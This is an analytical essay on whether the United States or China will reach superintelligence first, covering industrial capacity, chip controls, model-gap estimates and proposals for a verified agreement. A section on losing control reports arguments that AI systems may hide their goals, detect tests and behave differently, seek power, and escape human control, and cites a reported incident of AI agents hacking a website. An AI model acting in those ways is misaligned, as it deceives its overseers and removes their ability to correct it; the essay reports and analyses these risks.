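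Dean has become more doubtful about China's progress in lithography, on which everything else depends. After talking to experts, he put the chance that China would move as fast as in the scenario closer to 30 percent than 50. He has since discussed China's trouble with advanced lithography, and a widening gap in computing power, on *Buying Into the Singularity*, Reserve's podcast about AI and investment. Without better lithography machines, China's robots could build more chip factories, but those factories would make chips with older, less efficient designs.

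His other corrections are more favourable to China. He now expects it to have four to ten times as many robots as the United States, compared with five times originally. In the scenario, robots learn mainly from realistic video simulations. He now thinks they may instead learn from people who wear cameras while they work, or by practising in warehouses full of other robots. Both methods would suit a country with many factory workers and cheap robots.

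Politics and power shortages also slow the United States in the scenario. Hostility to wind and solar power leaves it short of electricity, new gas turbines take two to three years to arrive, and in 2028 its AI companies build more computing capacity abroad than at home. By 2032 unemployment has reached 10 percent, and the president makes it harder for companies to replace workers with AI. One reader objected that electricity need not be a problem, because a $20,000 chip needs only about $4,100 of solar panels and batteries to run almost around the clock in Texas. That estimate leaves out land, installation and tariffs, but even with those added, getting permission to build would probably be a bigger obstacle than cost.

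China's victory also depends on slow progress in AI. In the scenario's other branch, an American company discovers a much more efficient kind of algorithm and has superintelligence within months, too soon for China's factories to matter. Dean thinks fast progress favours the United States because it starts with more computing power and China has less time to multiply its robots and chips. Recent evidence points towards faster progress. Dean assumed that the length of coding tasks AI can finish would double about every six months for the rest of the 2020s, but by METR's measure it was doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026. If that pace continues, superintelligence could arrive well before 2034, when China's chip production overtakes the West's in the scenario.

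## The view that no country wins outright

Perhaps no country will ever have more than half of world output or be able to dominate the rest. AI might spread through each economy too slowly for any country to pull far ahead. Rivals might stay so close that being first hardly matters. The countries in the race might also lose control of their AI or agree to stop racing.

### Slow adoption

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks great powers rise by using new technologies widely, not by inventing them first. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve the work of many industries. He disagrees with the usual account, which credits a country's lead in a few new industries, because he thinks such industries are too small to lift a whole economy. For example, cotton textiles account for only a small part of Britain's growth after it mechanised spinning,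 according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), an IMF review of his book.

In Stanford HAI's 2022 interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, Ding said the United States became the leading economic power between 1870 and 1914 through its wide use of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built very sophisticated machine tools. But American firms used such tools in many more industries to make interchangeable parts, and their productivity grew faster.

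Ding's evidence is mostly about engineers. Britain trained too few. Germany trained plenty, but taught them theory and did little to connect them with industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act created universities in every state to teach practical subjects. By Ding's count, the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred within a few decades, and many trained engineers. Private bodies such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia linked engineers in different industries. The theory also fits Japan, which many people expected to overtake the United States in the 1990s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains that Japan was good at inventing, but the United States had more software engineers and got more out of computers.

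The machine-tool case shows that having the best science was not enough to win. It is weaker evidence that engineers decided the outcome, because the United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and iron. The American victory was also limited, since in 1913 the country made about a third of the world's manufactured goods and could not have dictated terms to Europe.

Adoption was also slow. Britain had a much cheaper way of making wrought iron by the late 1700s, but Ding finds little effect on British growth until about 1815. He thinks AI might take four decades from the advances of the 2010s to raise national productivity. That would give every large country time to train its own engineers.

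But those delays came from technologies that needed people to install them, and a country that wanted more engineers had to build schools and wait for students to graduate. If AI could do an engineer's work, a company could run another copy whenever it had a spare chip. The AI could also direct a factory's workers, as in the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion. The country with the best AI and the most chips might then also be the best at adoption, and so regain its advantage.

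More engineers would not remove every delay. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old AI model, partly because certifying a new one for secret military work can take more than a year. AI might do the paperwork faster, but officials would still have to trust the result.

The best reply to Ding is that an industrial explosion doesn't need the whole economy to adopt AI. The leader Kokotajlo describes starts with some converted car factories. Suppose automated mines and factories make up 1 percent of an economy and double their output every year, which is roughly the speed Binder calculated. After seven years they produce more than the whole economy did at the start, even if every hospital and law firm still works the old way. So Ding's theory is a good guide while AI still needs people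 to put it to use, but a poor one once machines can build more machines.

### No finish line

Graylin has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States, and wrote his critique for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He argues that AI has no finish line, because it keeps improving and rivals can reproduce each advance. He compares a lead in AI to the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years, from the first American atomic test in 1945 to the first Soviet one in 1949. The monopoly did not give the United States lasting control over its rival.

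The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it sounds, because robot factories, unlike bombs, could build more of themselves. If they doubled in number every year, a country with a four-year monopoly would have sixteen times as many as it started with by the time its rival built its first.

Graylin's better evidence is the size of today's lead. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. If robot factories doubled every year, a three-month head start would mean only 19 percent more factories, and China's larger industrial base would easily outweigh that. He also notes that a recent batch of Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. He argues that when good AI is cheap, the advantage goes to whoever uses it most. He thinks that even if the United States reached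 superintelligence first, its advantage "could evaporate in a matter of weeks or months" unless it launched an all-out attack on China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the point more generally by dividing AI ability into numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to believe that at some level, AI can overpower anyone whose AI is one level lower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that each step helps only a little, so that a country might need level 30 AI to overpower a rival at level 15. They cite Ding's work with Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. If robots improve slowly, slightly better AI would not help a country make many more such weapons. Theft or sabotage could also shrink its lead.

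Someone could accept all of this and still expect a winner, because a lead of months may mean a huge gap in ability. At the pace of *AI 2027*, a rival six months behind could well be at level 15 when the leader reached level 30. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the rival would be more like a level or two behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that an intelligence explosion could open a large gap. They answer that the leader might then lose control of its AI, which is a different argument from saying the rival would keep up.

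A country could also win with AI no better than its rivals', if its economy grew faster for long enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. This is a good answer to the claim that a race without a finish line has no winner. But the United States would have to keep growing faster for a decade while China tried to copy whatever made American factories multiply faster.

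### Why a race could defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence would let the first country to build it overpower all the others, despite their nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments know this. It concludes that racing to build superintelligence would be self-defeating, because under these assumptions a race would be extremely dangerous for the country doing it. The usual conclusion from the same assumptions is that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China, with a programme like the Manhattan Project.

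The rival might go to war to stop the leader's project. If it did not understand the danger, it would not be racing, so the leader would have no reason to hurry. If it did understand, it would probably notice the giant data centres and might attack them. It might hold back if it expected to win, but it would expect that only if it were so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

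If the leader avoided war, it could still lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would keep pace. But the faster AI improves, the less time its developers have to find ways of controlling it, which makes a loss of control more likely.

If the leading country kept control of its AI, the few officials or executives in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals. They could ignore its courts and legislature, or stage a coup. The United States might defeat China and stop being a democracy, which would strictly count as a win for the country but which most of its citizens might regret.

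### What if nobody controls the AI?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) approach the same problem from international relations and describe three risks for a country that races. As in earlier arms races, a rival could overtake it, or it could trigger a war. The new risk is that a superintelligence powerful enough to make one country dominant over all others could take that position itself.

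They explain how this might happen. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they mostly don't know why the AI behaves that way. An AI that shares their goals can look the same in training as one that is only trying to pass the test. Recent models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to seek them and to hide its intentions. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards, citing investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

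An industrial explosion could make loss of control harder to reverse. An AI that depends on people to run its power stations and replace its chips has to keep them cooperating, but it no longer has to once robots can do that work. Factories might keep multiplying in China and the United States with neither government in charge of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how people could also lose control gradually, without a revolt, as competition pushes them to hand one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take those decisions back.

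Nobody knows how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50 percent or more. But an AI could seek power without getting it, so a country could still win even if such an AI emerged.

Aschenbrenner replies that the leader could pause to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then make China accept its safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also need a government that cared about such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

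### Would rational countries hold back?

Whether a government should race depends on how much it would gain from winning alone. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The numbers below are illustrative scores for one country, where higher is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum drew up the column that represents the case for racing, a view they oppose.

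| Outcome | Case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, then on Katzke and Futerman's scores, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. This is why they think an agreement could work even if inspectors might miss some cheating.

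Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores are less favourable to their own conclusion, because racing never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The table leaves out the possibility that one country's decision to race may provoke the other, and their case depends on it. Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race could provoke China to start racing. They see no sign of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that the US has itself loosened its controls on chip exports.

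Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government might race anyway. If American leaders saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if they held back, and they considered the two outcomes equally bad, they would go ahead. This is the strongest argument for racing, and the only peaceful answer to it is to reduce the chance that China would build superintelligence if the United States held back.

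### A verified agreement

The most detailed proposal for doing so is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

The agreement starts with chips because they are easier to count than ideas. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could decide together where new chips go. They would find existing chips by looking for giant data centres and tracing sales records. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says the group expects this to locate 98.5 percent of them. The chips would then go to data centres where each side could check what the other was doing. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. It might add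 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, according to an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

With the chips under inspection, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was about as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. An older proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter. It would halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead safely, but let people keep the AI they already had.

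Plan A also restricts industry, because a tie in AI could still produce an industrial winner, as in Alexander's example. Countries would let their economies double no more than once a year and would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that other countries could inspect. Life would still change very quickly. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, well before Ding's four decades are up.

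If every country grew at the maximum rate the limit allows, their shares of world output would stay the same. American leaders might not regard that as a tie, because China would keep the largest manufacturing sector while the United States would give up its lead in AI.

The plan accounts for cheating. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A collapse of the agreement would be more dangerous. Kokotajlo expects that companies could then restart the race with 10 or even 100 times the computing power they had when they stopped. Plan A therefore calls for the chips added since the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both might build their new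 data centres in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

That is a lot to ask of two governments that distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman recognise that arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. They think superintelligence would be easier to police than most weapons because it would need enormous data centres separate from ordinary business. Plan A cannot count on that separation, because it would open nearly all AI computing to inspection, including the computing both economies would run on.

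Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't expect Plan A to happen. They put the chance of it or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years, as Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The first and last estimates together imply a 3 to 10 percent chance that an agreement starts and lasts ten years without being badly weakened.

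People who expect a winner explain such low odds by arguing that a country that thinks it can win won't accept a draw. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, applies this to China. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and lists what China makes more of, including electricity, batteries, industrial robots and machine tools. A country rising that fast may see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. The critique also points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, apart from the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none. But he agreed that if China were catching up, it would have much less reason to sign, although the United States would have more. An agreement probably requires both countries to fear losing at the same time.

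## Which country is likely to reach superintelligence first

The United States is more likely than China to reach superintelligence first. Its best AI models were probably about half a year ahead in mid-2026, and it has about five times as much computing power. No other country has AI companies close to theirs. But half a year is a short lead, and several things could erase it.

### How far apart the best models are

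The usual way to measure the gap is to find an older American model that does about as well as a new Chinese one and count the months between their releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from another Chinese company. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, uses this method for Kimi K3, a very large model from Moonshot AI, with two indexes that each combine many tests.

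| Chinese model, 2026 | Basis of the comparison | American model it matched | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, hacking only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3, July | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
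| Kimi K3, July | scaling01, Epoch index | between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The same model can appear two months behind or eight, depending on the tests used. Companies tend to publish their most favorable results, and they can train a model to do well on popular public tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. On one of the private tests, which requires rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97 and 100 percent.

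CAISI combined its results with a method from school examinations. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Tasks that nearly every model solves have little effect on the estimated abilities, so near-perfect scores on easy tests do not hide a gap on hard ones. By this method, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

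The Epoch index works in a similar way. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model works as an agent, both strengths of Kimi K3. That index may be the better guide to which model a business should buy. But superintelligence means being better than humans at nearly all mental work, so the broader measures, which show longer gaps, matter more here.

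Headlines often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These percentages are differences in scores, and converting them into months requires knowing how hard the last few points are to gain.

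Kimi K3's release convinced some people that the US had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at designing web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it still trailed the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it never gained full control of the target software in 41 tries, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These tests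 cover only hacking, but they are harder to prepare for than a web design contest.

The gap seems to have narrowed. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and never less than four, according to the research group Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking for most of 2025 but 4 to 7 months in 2026. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes these figures in *Import AI 465*. But in late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

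All these gaps measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The relevant measure for the industrial contest is how long China will take to reach America's current level, which could be much longer. On the Epoch index, scaling01 found Anthropic gaining about 25 points a year and Z.ai, the fastest Chinese company, about 16. At those rates, if Z.ai were 10 points behind, Anthropic would have passed Z.ai's current level about five months ago, but Z.ai would need more than seven months to reach Anthropic's current level. If American progress sped up again, the gap measured backward could shrink even as China fell further behind.

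Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. From past trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it about 11 months after its release. The fastest Chinese companies, on their own trends, would take about nine months and match it in late December 2026. The forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and assumes the trends continue, but it should soon be testable. A lead of nine to eleven months would be a considerably greater advantage than the two or three months Graylin describes.

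### Chips, export controls and smuggling

The American lead rests largely on computing power, which AI companies need to train models, run experiments and operate the finished models. A Federal Reserve analysis in October 2025 found that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 percent, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated 75 and 15 percent for 2024, so the ratio had barely changed.

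Chip production in 2026 suggests that the balance of AI computing power is now moving in America's favour. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis estimating that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If the world's AI computing power doubled in a year and China got only 4 percent of the addition, its share would fall from 14 to 9 percent. Each of Nvidia's best chips is also five to eight times as powerful as one of Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, according to David Feith in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours a hard line on China.

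Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It can do so because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, depends on American and allied equipment. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. By these figures, American companies bought roughly six times as much computing power that year.

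China would have even less without smuggling. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and that the smuggling happened several buyers down the line.

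AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes how hard chip smuggling is to police, partly because data centres often leave new computers in their boxes for weeks or months. When Nvidia tried to check shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. The testimony establishes that smuggling happens but not how much. According to Anthropic, a single criminal case against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people involves servers worth $2.5 billion.

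Chinese companies can also rent American chips that they cannot buy. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not acted by May. If the 14 percent covers only chips inside China, Chinese companies can use more than that.

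Legal sales could help China more than either method. Astral Codex Ten cites an Institute for Progress projection in which the American advantage in new computing power for 2026 falls from at least tenfold to about twofold if Nvidia can sell China its advanced chips. The US government has already loosened some of its controls, so a large part of the American advantage depends on decisions that one administration could reverse.

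China's own factories will probably not fill the gap this decade. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, and the chips perform worse. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, though it can still get older ones and have them serviced. China also struggles to produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. In 2025 Huawei's newest system used about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, even with parts made in Taiwan and South Korea. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States and its allies tighten controls on equipment.

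Like Dean, the group thinks China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. But it expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when the American advantage in chips should still be large.

### What if China pooled its chips?

The computing power that one project can use matters more than a country's total. In the United States, several companies divide the chips and use many of them to serve customers. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, which had the most, held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, while DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. If the Chinese government put two-thirds of the country's chips into one project, that project would have 10 percent of the world total. The group assumed the leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent by then.

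| Who is competing | American share, % | Chinese share, % | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in each country | 75 | 15 | 5 times |
| Google and DeepSeek | 15 | 1 | 15 times |
| Leading American company, pooled Chinese project | 15 to 20 | 10 | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Both countries pool two-thirds | 50 | 10 | 5 times |

Pooling would therefore remove most of the American advantage even if China gained no new chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in Aschenbrenner's trend, a fivefold advantage is a lead of a little over eight months, and a twofold advantage less than four. To get ahead, China would have to pool nearly all its chips while the leading American company had less than 15 percent. The United States could respond by pooling its chips too, which would restore the original ratio.

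The group's scenario has China start pooling chips in 2026, but there is little sign of this. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having so many companies makes China's AI industry hard to cripple, but it also spreads scarce chips thinly. To build one big project, the government would have to take chips from companies that are doing well with them.

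China might compensate with more researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks this would hardly help, because in its model even a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best, would make progress only 25 times as fast. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model also implies that four times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast, if speed rises by the same proportion with each doubling. The group argues more convincingly that China's advantage in researchers may not be so large, because American companies recruit from the whole world.

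### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that policy that year could decide how large the American lead would be. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres to Chinese companies and prevents them from copying American models. By 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is growing, and China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic reasons that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that better AI then helps to build its successor.

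In the second scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across much of the developing world. Anthropic introduces the scenarios with a warning that China could overtake the United States, but in this one American models are still slightly ahead, by about as much as they are now. The scenarios therefore present a choice between keeping a short American lead and extending it.

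Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals. Chinese companies compete with it at low prices, and the proposals would make it harder for them to train models and sell them abroad. This is a reason to look for other evidence on its main premise, that Chinese companies keep up largely by evading controls and by distillation, though it doesn't make Anthropic's figures wrong. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models, and calls this industrial espionage.

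Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) disputes this. It describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies and officials have recast as theft and a national security threat. Fudan is a Chinese state university, so it is not neutral either. Even if distillation is common, a company that uses it may still depend on someone else having built the stronger model.

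The lead depends more on how far Chinese companies would fall behind without distillation, which nobody has measured. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficient use of few chips. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. If efficiency and the ease of catching up explain much of China's progress, tighter controls would still widen the American lead, but perhaps not to two years.

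### What could put China ahead

A Chinese company might discover a method that needs much less computing power. A method five times as efficient would cancel out the American advantage in chips if it stayed secret. But secrets rarely last long, because companies learn a good deal from one another's papers, products and former employees. Once American companies had the method, they could use it with five times as many chips. The best-known example of such a breakthrough, DeepSeek's 2025 model R1, was also overstated. Early reports gave its training cost as $6 million, but a later analysis put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, according to the AI Futures Project.

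China could close the gap in a day by stealing a finished American model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. But China would still have far fewer chips, so it could run fewer copies of the model to do research on the next one. In *AI 2027*, China steals American weights and still never quite catches up. Theft alone would probably produce a tie, and China would need something else, such as pooling its chips or an American pause, to take the lead.

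Existing safety laws add too little to the cost of training to slow the United States much, but a complete halt by the United States alone could erase its lead. If China needs nine months to reach the current American level, a six-month halt would cut the lead to three months, and a year-long halt would probably put China ahead. Most people who want a pause therefore want both countries to join it.

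The real order could also differ from the public test results, because companies do not release all their models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. In July scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back stronger models because they were unsure what the government would let them release, and that Kimi K3 had caught up only with the previous generation. OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Anthropic says Chinese companies have also started to keep their best models private, so the hidden part of the gap could favour either side. That hidden part would probably be largest during an intelligence explosion, when a company would have good reason to use its best AI for research and keep its abilities secret.

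## Which country starts with more industrial capacity

If the United States reaches superintelligence first, it will start with less industrial capacity than China. China manufactures more, uses more than twice as much electricity and installs nine times as many industrial robots each year. But the United States, the European Union and Japan together manufacture more than China does, and companies in these allied economies make some of the parts that China finds hardest to replace.

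### Factories, power and robots

| Measure | China | United States | China's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4.66 trillion | $2.91 trillion | 1.6 times |
| Electricity demand, 2025 | 10,573 TWh | 4,536 TWh | 2.3 times |
| Growth in electricity demand, 2025 | 503 TWh | 131 TWh | 3.8 times |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9 times |

Value added is the value of factories' output minus the cost of their materials and parts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The manufacturing figures come from Cargoson's *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?*, the electricity figures from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), and the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

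China has about 28 percent of world manufacturing, more than three times its share in 2004, while the American share has fallen from 22 to 17 percent, according to *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). Chinese manufacturing grew 6.1 percent in 2025, to about $4.85 trillion, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year*. *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (ITIF, 2025) cites a United Nations projection that the American share will fall to 11 percent by 2030. Recent data do not point to such a steep drop. *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* (Baldwin, 2025) found that the American share rose slightly between 2020 and 2022, and that China's steep rise ended around 2015.

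China generates more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India combined (Evans and Nam, 2026, *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*). The increase in its demand in 2025 alone was about a ninth of total US electricity use.

China's lead is widest in robots. It installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, up from 54 percent a year earlier. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), China had about 2 million in use at the end of 2024, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, the next largest user.

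### Why the totals can mislead

The size of China's lead in manufacturing depends on how economists measure it. By value added, China produces more than the United States, Japan and Germany together. By gross output, the total value of what factories sell, it produced more than the next eight countries together in 2022, according to Baldwin's figures. Gross output counts a sheet of steel when the mill sells it and again as part of the car, so it exaggerates the manufacturing output of a country that makes its own steel, parts and cars. But an industry that has to expand by itself needs that kind of long domestic supply chain. Value added counts a million dollars of patented drugs the same as a million dollars of lathes, even though a million dollars buys more lathes in China. So the value-added estimate that China produces 1.6 times as much as the United States is probably too low for the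 kind of manufacturing that builds machines.

Capacity figures can exaggerate the growth in China's electricity supply. China's generating capacity rose by 16 percent in 2025, or roughly 540 gigawatts, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The electricity it generated rose by only 4.8 percent. Most of the new capacity was solar, and China's solar panels produced about an eighth of what they would in constant full sunlight. But industry uses well over half of China's electricity and only about a quarter of America's, so China's lead in electricity for industry is larger than its lead in total electricity.

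China also has spare generating capacity. Most of its coal plants run less than half the time, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of where China and the West each lead in AI and the industries behind it. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice what the United States could. Huawei's systems need 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so this would be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. If China could make the chips, that would still be enough to match the United States.

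Robot statistics are the least reliable. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports that Chinese factories made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, but the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 600,000 new ones worldwide, so the two must be counting different things. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also warns that Chinese firms have a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, which governments subsidise, and that start-ups eager to advertise large orders may inflate their sales figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US government that it is nearly impossible to estimate demand for robots and their parts, partly because companies keep the numbers private.

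China looks less advanced in robots per worker. It has 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, fewer than the United States, Japan (446) or South Korea (1,220), according to the International Federation of Robotics. But since China has 2 million robots, that density implies about 120 million factory workers, roughly nine times as many as in the United States. That workforce would be an advantage in the first stage of an industrial explosion, when AI directs human workers.

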